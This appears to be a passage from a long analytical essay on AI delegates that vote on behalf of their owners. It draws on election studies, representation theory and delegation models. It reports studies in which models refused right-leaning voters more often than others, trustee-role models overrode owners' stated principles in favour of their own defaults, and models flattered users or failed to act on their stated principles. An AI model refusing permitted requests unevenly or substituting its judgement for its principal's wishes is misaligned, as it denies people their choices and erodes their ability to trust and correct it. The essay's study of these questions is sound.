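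Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, propose a duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy agents. The software itself can't bear the duty, because it isn't a legal person and has no assets to pay damages. They doubt that courts would create the duty by themselves, so a legislature or regulator would have to impose it. It would include four obligations:

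- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
- don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners against their interests;
- use the data the agent collects only for the user's task, unless she gives informed consent to something else;
- get her approval before certain high-stakes actions.

Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure alone is not enough, because a user may never see the options that the agent passed over. A voter who hasn't read the ballot guide is in the same position. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would make providers register with the Federal Trade Commission and ban agents from benefiting the provider to the user's detriment.

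The proposal has two gaps for political delegates. It would start with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance, so it might cover a delegate that votes shares but probably not one that fills in a ballot. It also targets conflicts of interest, so nobody would break a duty of loyalty if Tom's delegate leaned towards rent control because of its training data and no company gained from this.

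### The Japanese election test

The best evidence on what delegates read comes from a study of Japan's lower-house election of February 2026, which is also the source of Hall's remark about left-of-centre voters and the Communist Party. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 requests from invented voters to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI during the last week of the campaign. Each request gave the voter's gender and region, and whether the area was urban or rural. Most also gave the voter's opinion on one of twelve issues, such as nuclear power or defence spending. The model had to search the web and pick one of eleven parties.

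When the voter gave no opinion, the models did not share a left-wing lean. Three of the five chose the conservative Liberal Democratic Party in 41% to 50% of cases, and none chose the Communists in more than about 7%. Adding a single left-leaning opinion, opposition to a constitutional amendment, raised the Communist share by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Demographic traits moved recommendations by at most 7 points, which suggests that guesses based on the owner's demographics matter much less once she states an opinion.

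The Communists oppose amending the constitution, so the advice was defensible for any one voter. But at least one other party shared every left-leaning position they held, and a faithful set of delegates would have spread these voters more widely. The advice on China was worse. Saying that Japan should build cooperative relations with China raised the Communist share by 60 points in GPT-5 Mini and 42 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. But when a newspaper asked the parties about strengthening ties with China, the Communists answered "neither", while two other parties were in favor.

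Miyazaki and Hall blame the party's newspaper, which is open to AI models, and the news sites that block them. Party websites were the main type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, compared with 13% for national newspapers.

Their other results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The version of Grok that searched only the web relied mainly on national newspapers in 48% of its answers, but opposition to the amendment still raised its Communist share by 97 points. In March, Miyazaki and Hall ran the test again with web search on and off. Without search, the effect weakened substantially in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not in the other two models they retested. Among newer models, left-leaning opinions raised GPT-5.4's Communist share by 56 points with search and 60 without it, and Claude Opus 4.6's by 43 with search and 42 without it. Turning off search doesn't remove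 what a model learned in training, and the training data may well have included the party's open newspaper.

The weighted formula can't fully describe this result. It places the delegate between the owner's view and the model's default, but the models rarely chose the Communists by default, and the voters had never mentioned the party. The lean appeared only when a model inferred a party from a voter's opinion, so a provider that tested its model without a profile would have missed it.

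GPT-5 Mini also refused right-leaning voters more often, declining to name a party for 21% of them and 16% of left-leaning voters. Among voters who wanted to limit foreign workers, it declined for 38%. If each refusal counted as an abstention, 1,000 right-leaning owners would cast about 790 votes and 1,000 left-leaning owners about 840. Neither version of Grok refused. This difference between models probably comes from how each company trains them to handle sensitive topics, so an owner's choice of provider could determine whether her delegate votes.

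The test exaggerates the problem for a well-built delegate in one respect. Each voter gave at most one opinion, while the students in the Stanford class answered a series of questions. A fuller profile would give the model more information to tell the left-wing parties apart.

### Narrowing each source

Defenders of AI delegates can accept most of this evidence and argue that each influence is fixable. If an owner runs a downloadable model on her own hardware, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend, the provider can't change it, but the model still has whatever training put into it. Two downloadable models in the wealth experiment, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B, had gaps of $138 and $141 on flights, larger than GPT-5.5's.

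Owners could also choose their own defaults. Tom might tell his delegate to follow a taxpayers' association when his profile has no answer. If the association's position on rent control is 35 and fully replaces the model's default, the delegate's position becomes 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 35 = 38.5, and the delegate correctly votes no. A written instruction may not completely replace a trained default, but software can make the delegate abstain or ask Tom instead of relying on the default.

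Better training could also help, since an agent can evidently have personal information without basing its choices on it. In the wealth experiment, GPT-5-nano found the customers' financial details but made little use of them, and its gap on flights was only $13.

To address the information problem, Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) suggests that election commissions should publish the parties' positions in a form that software can read and compare, and that newspapers should negotiate access with AI companies. These changes would probably have helped the voters who wanted closer ties with China. But changing the sources may do less than Miyazaki and Hall's explanation implies. When they let Grok search posts on X as well as the web, no party's share of recommendations changed by more than two points.

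A duty of loyalty would mainly restrain the provider's commercial interests and would need public enforcement. Genasci Smith and colleagues expect few useful private lawsuits, because users can't see breaches and usually lose little money from each one. A voter loses no money when their delegate votes wrongly.

Tom can at least measure the problem on issues he has thought about. On rent control he knows his own view (40), and he can run the model with his profile (52) and without it (80). That gives w = (52 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.3, and repeating this on many issues would average out the noise. As the Japanese test showed, he would also need to check whether his delegate takes positions that neither he nor the default model would take.

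## The case that faithful representation is more than copying opinions

Tom's delegate could pass every test he can think of, vote exactly as he would on all ten propositions, and still serve him badly. Suppose Tom supports a water bond because he thinks it will replace the old pipes under his street, but the fiscal analysis on page 90 of the ballot guide shows that nearly all the money will go to a reservoir in another county. A delegate that had read the analysis and knew why Tom likes the bond would vote no rather than copy his yes.

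The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* distinguishes delegates, who follow the preferences of the people they represent, from trustees, who follow their own judgement about what to do. (An AI delegate, despite the name, can take either role.) On the view that faithful representation is more than copying opinions, an agent that never uses judgement fails its owner whenever her opinion rests on a mistake or she has no opinion to copy.

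### Burke's speech in Bristol

In November 1774 the voters of Bristol elected two members of Parliament who disagreed about how to represent them. Henry Cruger told the voters that a member should obey their instructions. Edmund Burke, in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, accepted that a member should listen to his constituents, work hard for them and put their interests before his own. But he thought a member also owed them his own judgment, and that one who gave it up to follow their opinion "betrays, instead of serving" them.

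Burke had two arguments against binding instructions from voters. The first was that lawmaking requires reasoning, and such instructions let people who may be three hundred miles from the debate decide the question before it starts. He conceded that if government were only a matter of will, the voters' will should win. The second was that Parliament was the assembly of one nation, not a "congress of ambassadors" from rival interests, so a member should resist a local interest that would harm everyone else.

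Burke's argument about discussion applies well to AI delegates, because Tom might fill in his profile in March, months before anyone publishes the fiscal analysis of the bond. His argument about the nation counts against the whole project, because giving every citizen an agent creates the congress of ambassadors he rejected. A trustee in Burke's full sense would sometimes vote against Tom's interests for the good of the country, and few people would pay for a delegate that did that.

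Burke voted against the wishes of his constituents in Bristol, including over trade with Ireland. By 1780 he had annoyed them so much that he withdrew from the poll and took a safe seat from a patron. He may well have been right about the issues, but the voters could still remove him.

### Acting for someone without imitating them

In 1967, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave an example that doesn't depend on Parliament or the national interest. Jones is bad with figures, so he sends a representative to a financial conference. When a decision comes up, the representative should do what Jones would want, or what is best for him, rather than what Jones would do himself. Jones would panic at the figures and probably choose wrongly, and he clearly didn't send a representative to do the same.

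A person's wishes can also differ from his welfare. Tom supports the bond and wants new pipes, but the bond wouldn't replace his. A delegate that votes against it serves his wishes, even though it contradicts his opinion. Suppose instead that the bond would replace his pipes but raise his taxes by more than the pipes are worth to him. A delegate that votes against it would then put its own estimate of his welfare above something he wants.

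Pitkin thought a representative should act in people's interests while staying responsive to their wishes. The people represented don't need a view on every detail, but they must be able to object. If they do, the representative should do as they ask unless their own interests give a good reason not to. Pitkin advised theorists to preserve this tension between interests and wishes instead of resolving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a common criticism that she never adequately explained how to identify people's objective interests. This is a practical problem for an AI delegate, because the model will produce some estimate of its owner's interests whether or not anyone has a good theory of them.

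Pitkin also described several positions between strict obedience and full independence. They translate easily into settings for an AI delegate:

- vote only on explicit instructions;
- use some discretion, but ask the owner about anything new or controversial;
- vote as the owner would probably want until she says otherwise;
- do what seems best, except where the owner has set conditions;
- do what seems best in every case.

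The students' delegates in the Stanford class used roughly the middle setting. They had to guess how their owners would vote, but had no instructions to improve on their owners' opinions.

### Choosing an agent that already agrees

Jane Mansbridge, a political theorist at Harvard, distinguishes four forms of representation. Promissory representation, in which candidates make promises and voters check whether they kept them, is the only one that looks much like following instructions. An anticipatory representative does what she expects voters to approve of at the next election. A gyroscopic representative follows her own principles and common sense. A surrogate represents people outside her district, as when a legislator from Ohio speaks up for union members in Texas.

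AI delegates could take any of these forms. A preferences file works like a list of promises. A delegate that learns from its owner's ratings is anticipatory, and might get better at writing reasons she likes than at voting well. Tom wants his delegate to follow a taxpayers' association when his profile has no answer, which would make the association his surrogate.

The gyroscopic form suggests that an owner could instead get a faithful delegate by picking one that already agrees with them. Mansbridge (2008) argues in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* that voters can spend relatively little effort monitoring and punishing a representative who shares their goals and has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty. Choosing carefully at the start works best when future decisions are unpredictable and the agent needs flexibility and is hard to monitor, all of which is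 true of AI delegates.

An owner could test several models on issues she knows well, without giving them her profile, and choose the one whose defaults are closest to her views. But the Japanese election test showed that a model's defaults don't always predict what it does once it has a voter's opinion. Mansbridge's model also assumes an agent with an inner motivation to pursue the shared goals, and the owner of a software delegate has only a pattern of past votes to judge it by.

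### When judgement is worth the bias

Economists have a simple way to compare the benefit of an agent's knowledge with the harm from its bias. Suppose a policy can take any value on a scale, such as how much to spend on water pipes. The best policy for the owner is θ. She doesn't know θ, but her best guess is m, and the variance of θ around that guess is σ². Her loss is the squared distance between the chosen policy and θ, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

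If she decides alone and chooses a policy x, then

expected loss = E[(x − θ)²] = (x − m)² + σ²

She does best by choosing her guess, x = m, which leaves a loss of σ². An informed delegate knows θ but has a bias b, so it chooses θ + b:

loss = (θ + b − θ)² = b²

Delegation is therefore better for the owner when the delegate's bias is smaller than the typical error in the owner's guess (b² < σ²).

If σ is 0.5, the owner's loss from deciding alone is 0.25. Her loss from delegating is 0.09 when the delegate's bias is 0.3, so she should let it decide. If the bias is 0.6, that loss rises to 0.36, and she should decide herself.

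A delegate that copies her opinion perfectly chooses m, so its expected loss is σ², the same as hers. It saves her an evening, but its decisions are no better than the ones she would have made without reading anything. This is the simplest form of the third view.

The comparison favors the trustee role because it assumes that the delegate knows θ exactly. If the delegate's information has an error with variance s², unrelated to θ, its loss becomes b² + s². With a bias of b = 0.3 and s = 0.4, the loss is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so there is no longer an advantage over deciding alone.

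It also matters whether she knows the bias. If she knew it was exactly 0.3, she could tell the delegate to aim 0.3 lower and lose nothing. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6, the average bias is still 0.3, but the expected loss is (0 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.18, twice the 0.09 loss from an uncorrected bias of exactly 0.3. Delegation still beats deciding alone here, but an owner who looked only at the average bias would be too confident.

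### Values, accuracy and reach

Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) generalize this comparison in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They point out that the classic economic models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. Their framework lets the principal be uncertain about the agent's values and accuracy. It also adds reach, meaning the options the agent has that she wouldn't.

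In one of their examples, a delegate's better information doesn't make up for his different values. Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she always opens it. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before choosing. If he shared Alice's values, letting him decide would earn her about 2.33 on average. But Bob values every payoff at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. He therefore sometimes opens the box when, given what he knows, Alice would want it left closed, and sometimes leaves it closed when she would want it opened. Her average falls to about 1.92, which is less than the 2 she gets on her own, so she should decide for herself even though Bob knows more.

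A delegate's access to more options can reverse the answer. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each faces a box drawn from those they can access. Alice can access three boxes and earns 0.67 on average. Bob can access the same three and two better ones, and earns 1.9. Alice would gain from sending Bob even if he charged her a fee of 1, because she would still keep 0.9.

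A political delegate can take part in more decisions than its owner if it can respond to every public consultation or attend every council meeting. But if it can bargain, it can also agree to a bad deal that its owner would never have been offered, so a high rate of agreement with its owner on a fixed list of votes isn't a good reason to let it negotiate.

Herrmann and colleagues also prove that trusting a delegate with every possible decision requires much more than trusting it with some. Even if the delegate shares its owner's values, she must have what they call total trust in it. For example, if she learned that the delegate expected a measure to save her city at least $1 million, she would have to expect at least that much too, and the same would have to hold for every other quantity. If their values may differ, she must also agree with the delegate's ranking of any two options once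 she knows its beliefs and values. Intuitively, this is because she has handed over every choice, and any disagreement could affect one of them.

For a narrower set of decisions, she can disagree with the agent and still gain by delegating to it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Her forecaster always gives either 60% or 40%, but she believes that it always rains after a 60% forecast and never after a 40% one. She should let the forecaster decide whether to take a bet on rain, whatever the price, because she never does worse than by deciding alone and sometimes does better. If a bet that pays a dollar when it rains is priced at 55 cents, the forecaster buys it only when rain is coming, while she would refuse it on her own. At 90 cents the forecaster wrongly refuses even when rain is coming, but she would have refused too.

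The theorems assume that both sides are perfectly consistent maximisers of expected utility, which Herrmann and colleagues admit is rarely true, especially of neural networks. In a longer version of the paper, they suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error when to delegate, seeing from the results of each choice who decides better. They think this suits repeated, low-stakes decisions. It would be difficult in politics even when the stakes are low, because a voter seldom finds out whether a water bond was good for her.

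### An experiment with both roles

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model acts as a trustee instead of a delegate. GPT-4o invented 100 American voters (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents) and wrote a biography for each. Models then voted on these people's behalf on ten contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and on five where experts largely agree: carbon emissions, vaccination, water fluoridation, free trade and genetically modified (GM) food. Each policy also appeared in an opposite wording, so a yes to one version meant a no to the other.

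Fulay and colleagues used four models: Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Newer models have since replaced all four. To find each model's default, the researchers asked it whether each policy would benefit society, without giving it a voter profile. The defaults were more often liberal than conservative on the contested policies and nearly always matched the experts on the expert-consensus policies.

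In the delegate role, the model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote. In the trustee role, it scored how good a yes and a no would be for the person, from 0 to 100, in the short term and in the long term. A formula then combined the scores:

value of a vote = a × short-term score + (1 − a) × long-term score

The vote went to the option with the higher value, and setting *a* low gave more weight to the long term. In another version, the model scored six five-year periods, and the formula multiplied the score for each later period by a further discount.

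Maria, one of the invented voters, is a Republican arts manager who cares for her elderly parents. In the delegate role, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. In the trustee role, it scored a yes vote at 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote at 75 for the short term and 50 for the long term. If the option with the higher weighted average wins, Maria's vote changes to yes when the long term gets more than half the weight.

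The table shows the share of votes on contested policies that matched the model's default when the trustee role was weighted heavily towards the long term. The rows for voter groups show averages across the four models.

| | Delegate role | Trustee role |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
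| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Asking for judgement moved every model towards its own default, which means it raised w in the weighted-default formula. It also shrank the gap between Republicans and Democrats from 73 points to 24. On average, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. A legislature of such trustees would look largely united even if its voters were divided.

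The same shift looks more attractive on the expert-consensus policies. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87% for Republican profiles and from 79% to 88% for low-income profiles. But the models' defaults nearly always matched the experts, so the experiment can't show whether the models used good judgement or simply followed defaults that happened to be right.

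GPT-4o mini was the exception, as its agreement with the experts fell slightly on average in the trustee role. It supported keeping tariffs low in every trustee vote, but when the question had the opposite wording, it supported raising them in 97% of votes. It was just as inconsistent about GM food. Claude Haiku supported allowing GM food in every trustee vote, but supported banning it in 86% of votes when the question proposed a ban. These models seem to have found benefits in whatever the question proposed. Fulay and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o mini wasn't capable enough to produce reliable scores.

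Better models may avoid these contradictions, but they won't necessarily lean less. In each company's pair, the larger model moved further towards its default on contested policies when it changed roles, though two pairs are weak evidence.

### Bias, interests or stereotypes?

Fulay and colleagues describe the shift on contested policies as bias. They may be right, but poorer people often gain from universal healthcare or a state pension, so a trustee that considered only their finances should support these policies more often. The prompts probably encouraged this, since several listed things like money, career and relationships for the model to consider, and none mentioned moral principles.

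Margaret Thompson, another of the invented Republicans, is in poor health and supports a daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. When it acted as her trustee, it gave a yes vote scores of 85 and 90 and a no vote scores of 50 and 40, so her vote is yes however the scores are weighted. Her belief in self-reliance does not appear in the trustee's reasoning. A human trustee could give that belief some weight, and Burke would have considered the good of the country rather than Margaret's finances.

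The main limit is that these voters are fictional, so nobody can ask Margaret how she would vote or whether she would thank the trustee in ten years. The delegate role's predictions could also be wrong. GPT-4o may have written stereotypical Republicans, and the models may then have predicted stereotypical votes for them, which would exaggerate the shift between the roles. Fulay and colleagues call for tests with real people, including whether they would approve of a trustee once they understood the trade-off. The original experiment cost only about $500 in model fees, so the main difficulty would be finding participants.

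### The objection of paternalism

Many people would object to Margaret's trustee even if its scores were correct. She presumably knows that she is ill and that a pension would help her, and she opposes it anyway. The trustee has given her no new information, but it casts her vote as if her principles shouldn't count.

Tom's water bond is different, because he would change his own vote if he read page 90. This suggests that a delegate may depart from its owner's opinion if she would agree with the change given the same information. Tom would agree, but Margaret probably wouldn't. Fulay and colleagues mention a more ambitious version of this idea, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition", which would align AI with the values people would hold if they were better informed, more rational and had more time to think. However, the more a delegate relies on an idealized version of its owner, the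 harder it is for the real owner to tell whether it represents her accurately.

Pure copying has a drawback too. Fulay and colleagues compare such copying to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Burke ended his remarks on instructions by promising Bristol his friendship and service, but added, "a flatterer you do not wish for".

Defenders of the trustee role can reply that an owner may choose, issue by issue, how much judgement to hand over. Choosing a trustee freely is no more paternalistic than asking a doctor to do what she thinks best. The loss comparison shows why one setting for everything is a poor choice. Suppose an owner faces these three issues:

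| | σ | b | Loss from copying (σ²) | Loss from judgement (b²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bond | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Rent control | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Abortion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Copying her opinion on all three issues gives a loss of 0.51, and using judgement on all three gives 0.54. Using judgement only on the water bond, and copying her opinion on the other two, reduces the loss to 0.35. She has thought hard about abortion and little in the ballot guide would change her view, so even a modest bias in the delegate's judgement outweighs the benefit of its knowledge on that issue.

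Expert consensus is only a rough guide to which issues belong in which group. Most economists favour free trade, but a steelworker whose job depends on a tariff may be right to vote for the tariff. Climate scientists can tell a voter what emissions will do, but not how much she should be willing to pay to reduce them. So she might accept the experts' facts but decide the trade-off herself.

The reply also depends on the owner knowing where she is ignorant. Tom felt sure about the water bond, so he would have told his delegate to copy his opinion on it. Some owners' opinions are also too unstable to copy reliably. Most people never change their software's settings, so in practice the provider would make the choice for them by setting the default. Fulay and colleagues warn that a general move towards trustees could concentrate power in the companies that supply the models, and say that users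 should at least know which role their agent plays.

Software could help by running both roles on every question and asking the owner only when the roles disagree. Tom would then hear about page 90 before his delegate voted. But some owners would get more questions than others. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, changing the role moved Republican profiles' agreement with the default by 43 points, so the two roles must have disagreed on at least 43 of every 100 contested votes. For Democratic profiles, the minimum was 6. A Republican owner might spend much of the time she had hoped to save answering her delegate's questions.

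## Which preferences to follow: what people say or what they choose

Nora owns a house in a California city and has spent an hour telling her delegate her political views. When it asked whether the city should allow more housing, she said yes. Measure H, on the November ballot, would let developers build four-storey apartment blocks near any train station. There is a station at the end of Nora's street, and she would vote no if she filled in the ballot herself.

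If a person says she supports a proposal but would vote against it, her delegate can't be faithful to both her stated preference and her revealed one. Most delegates learn only from stated preferences. Hall's team tested the Stanford students' delegates on ten yes-or-no answers it had held back, but those were also stated preferences, because the students had no shares at stake.

### What a vote reveals

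The economist Paul Samuelson set out the idea in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), although the name came later. He wanted a theory of demand based on what people buy, without guesses about how much satisfaction they get. If a shopper buys basket x when she could have afforded basket y, she has revealed that she prefers x. With p for the prices and p·x for the cost of basket x at those prices:

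x is revealed preferred to y if she buys x and p·y ≤ p·x

Samuelson added a consistency condition. If a shopper buys x when she could have afforded y, she must not buy y on another day when she could have afforded x. If she does, no single stable preference explains both purchases.

Voters supply much less evidence of their preferences than shoppers, who make hundreds of choices at changing prices. Nora gets one vote on Measure H, and the only alternative is the existing law. A no vote shows that she prefers the existing law, but not how strongly, or whether she would accept three storeys. Her past votes may mislead too. Suppose she voted against earlier housing measures because they came with a sales tax. A delegate that saw only the votes could easily conclude that she opposes new housing.

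A vote for a candidate bundles many policies together. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested how much information this loses, using policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The researchers fine-tuned language models on people's preferences between policies, then tested them on choices they hadn't seen. The models predicted these choices better than a "bundle rule", which assumed that each person supports every proposal from the candidate closest to their declared political orientation. A delegate that knew only whom its owner had voted for would probably make the same mistakes as the bundle rule.

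### Opinions made up on the spot

Some people have no settled opinion until somebody asks for one. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse used surveys that had put the same questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. Coin tosses would have produced 10. If everyone either has a fixed opinion or answers at random, and s is the share with a fixed opinion, then

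s + (1 − s)/2 = 13/20, so s = 0.3

Converse thought the all-or-nothing view, that people either hold a real opinion or have none, fitted best on a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business. On this reading, seven people in ten had no opinion for a delegate to copy.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman gave a kinder explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). Most people hold conflicting considerations about an issue, and they answer from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose 70% of the things Nora might think of favour new housing, and she goes with the majority of the first three. The chance that she says yes is

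0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

She would then give the same answer in two separate interviews about 66% of the time (0.784² + 0.216²). That is close to Converse's figure, even though Nora isn't deciding her answers by coin toss. Her yes in the interview and her no on the ballot could both be honest samples from the same mixture.

Which of the two theories is right affects how a delegate should be built. If Converse was right about most people, a longer interview mainly records more noise. If Zaller and Feldman were right, raising arguments on both sides helps, because the owner then draws on more of what she thinks. With 15 considerations instead of three, Nora would say yes about 95% of the time. The Stanford student's method of telling Claude to argue with him may therefore be a good one.

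### Wording and campaigns

People may agree more readily with "allow more housing" than with Measure H, which would amend the zoning code. In *When public opinion goes to the ballot box* (Grossmann 2022), Jonathan Robinson of Catalist, an American voter-data firm, described a study of this kind of gap. He and two political scientists, Christopher Warshaw and John Sides, matched about 200 state ballot measures with estimates of state opinion on the same topics. Ballot results and opinion had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, but very popular policies did much worse on the ballot. In Nevada, an estimated 86% of people supported background checks for all gun sales, but a 2016 measure to require them, written in longer and more legal language, got 50.4% of the vote.

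Surveys overstated ballot-box support for conservative proposals that polled well, such as parental consent for abortion, as well as for liberal ones. Morris (2021), in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling*, points out that polls sample all adults, while only some of them vote. Voters are somewhat more conservative than adults in general, which could explain the result on guns but not the one on abortion.

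Robinson's team suspected that a bias towards the status quo helped explain the gap between issue polls and ballot results. *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* (Robinson, Warshaw and Sides, 2023) reports survey experiments testing how much of the gap it explains. Some versions of a question stressed that a yes vote would change the current law. Robinson told Grossmann that this wording lowered support, mostly among people who were unsure or only weakly in favour, but didn't account for the whole gap. Questions that imitated the ballot's legal wording sometimes had just as large an effect.

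Campaigns also change opinion. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) estimates that the campaigns over two failed carbon tax measures in Washington State cut support by 20 percentage points. CalMatters found from polling on about 80 Californian measures that the vast majority lost support as election day approached, with an average fall of 6.6 points a month. Early polls are taken before any opposing campaign has started.

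So the date of an interview matters. If Nora's delegate interviewed her in March, it recorded what she thought before either side had tried to persuade her. We can't tell from the fall in support whether her November view is better because she has heard the objections or worse because some of them were false.

### Answers that sound better

Nora may also have known in March that she didn't want apartments on her street, and kept quiet because it sounded selfish. Social scientists call this social desirability bias. This bias is hard to distinguish from a change of mind, but Funk (2015) found a good way to do it in *How Accurate Are Surveyed Preferences for Public Policies?*

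Switzerland holds national referendums several times a year, and researchers telephone about 1,000 eligible voters within three weeks of each voting day to ask how they voted. Funk compared their answers with the official results of 184 referendums held between 1987 and 2007. The surveys asked about votes people had already cast, so later changes of mind shouldn't affect the comparison. The reported and actual shares of yes votes differed by 4.7 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in about a third of the referendums. The largest gap was in a referendum on better conditions for working mothers, where 72% of respondents said they had voted yes, but only 55% of voters had.

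The errors depended heavily on the subject:

| Aim of the proposals | Reported yes minus actual yes (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Make immigration easier | +12.0 |
| Extend gay rights or liberalise teenagers' sexual rights | +8.5 |
| Promote gender equality | +6.7 |
| Integrate Switzerland internationally | +5.6 |
| Protect the environment | +3.6 |
| Restrict immigration | −5.1 |

Funk found no significant gap between survey answers and actual votes on health, the retirement age or direct democracy. Overall, the surveys overstated support by 3.2 points when the main left-wing party backed a proposal and understated it by 1.7 points when the party opposed it. This lean appeared only on votes that people considered important, where admitting to an unpopular opinion is presumably most awkward. Some respondents also seem to have said they voted for the winning side when they hadn't.

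Funk could compare only totals, so the study doesn't show which people misreported their votes. Fewer than half of the people contacted took part, and those with unpopular opinions may have been more likely to refuse. For a delegate's owner, who has agreed to be interviewed, only the misreporting matters. It skews answers in one direction, and on many issues that is the same direction as the model defaults that Fulay and colleagues measured, which were more often liberal than conservative. On those issues, the two errors would add up.

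Another Swiss comparison is more favorable to surveys. Until 2003, some Swiss towns held secret ballots on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Each voter received a leaflet describing the applicant's attributes, such as age, sex, origin, education and language skills. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, recruited 1,979 citizens of those towns and asked them to accept or reject invented applicants with the same kinds of attributes.

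The best of the five survey designs showed two applicants side by side in a table. On average, its estimate of each attribute's effect was within 2 percentage points of the effect in the real ballots. In those ballots, voters were 15 to 19 points more likely to reject an applicant from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia than a similar Dutch applicant, and the survey reproduced this gap almost exactly. Respondents' choices therefore revealed a prejudice that many of them might have denied if asked directly.

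But the same survey predicted that voters would reject 21% of the real applicants, when they had rejected 37%. Respondents gave origin and education about the right importance but were too lenient overall. A delegate trained on such answers would reflect its owner's priorities but vote yes too often. This should be one of the easier errors to fix, since a handful of real votes could show how much stricter the delegate needs to be.

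Question format also made a large difference. When respondents read a short paragraph about one applicant at a time, the format closest to the real leaflets, origin had no statistically detectable effect, and 72% of respondents accepted everyone. With the side-by-side table, 56% accepted everyone. Hainmueller and colleagues think comparing two applicants made people pay more attention. Nora's delegate might likewise learn more by asking her to choose between two versions of Measure H than by asking whether she supports housing. The survey took place more than ten years after the last ballots, so some of the remaining differences may reflect changes in opinion.

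### Voting to express a view

In *Democracy and Decision* (1993), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky doubted that even a secret ballot reveals which result a voter wants. Suppose Nora believes Measure H would take $20,000 off the value of her house, and there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that her vote decides the result. The expected cost to her of voting yes is

$20,000 × 1/100,000 = $0.20

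If siding with renters is worth more than 20 cents to her, she votes yes, even though she would choose no if the decision were hers alone. On a neighbourhood committee where she had a 1 in 5 chance of deciding the outcome, the same vote would cost her an expected $4,000.

Expressive voting can't easily explain why Nora says yes and votes no. Neither her interview answer nor her single vote decides the outcome, so she risks about equally little by being generous in either. The theory could explain the difference if she expressed different things to different audiences, such as sympathy to an interviewer and loyalty to her neighbours in the voting booth. Robinson explains the American gap in nearly the opposite way. He thinks people become less certain once "it's actually on you to make the change", as if their one vote mattered.

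The theory is more useful as a warning about giving a delegate autonomy. When a delegate bargains in a small group, its choices may decide the outcome, and its owner's votes in large elections are then poor evidence of the deal she would want.

### Three delegates for Nora

Suppose Nora has faced five housing measures. She told interviewers she supported the aims of all five but voted for only two. A provider builds her three delegates from different records. The third is trained on both her interviews and her votes, and it learns that her stated support has led to a yes vote only 40% of the time.

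| Delegate trained on | Vote on Measure H | If her interview is the standard | If her own ballot is the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | yes | faithful | shirks |
| Past votes | no | shirks | faithful |
| Both | no | shirks | faithful |

The second and third delegates agree on Measure H but would differ on other issues. If Nora has always voted for the school bonds she said she liked, the third delegate can trust what she says about schools while discounting what she says about housing. On a subject she has never voted on, it can still use the interview, whereas the second delegate has no evidence. Five votes are little evidence, though, and the discount could be wrong.

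Even if a delegate can predict Nora's ballot more accurately, she still has to decide whether it should vote as she would or for what she told it she wants. Alternatively, she can have the third delegate ask her whenever the two conflict.

Ballots in public elections are also secret, so no delegate can look up how Nora voted. She would have to report her past votes herself, and Funk's results suggest that such reports are least reliable on sensitive subjects. Revealed preferences are easier to collect where there is a record of how each person voted, as there is for many shareholders and DAO members.

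### Whether models act on what they are told

A delegate may also record its owner's stated preference correctly but fail to act on it, because language models' own stated preferences don't always match their choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models which general principles they followed and then gave them concrete choices. Minor changes to a prompt often reversed the choice. Newer models have replaced the ones in this study, but later work finds similar problems.

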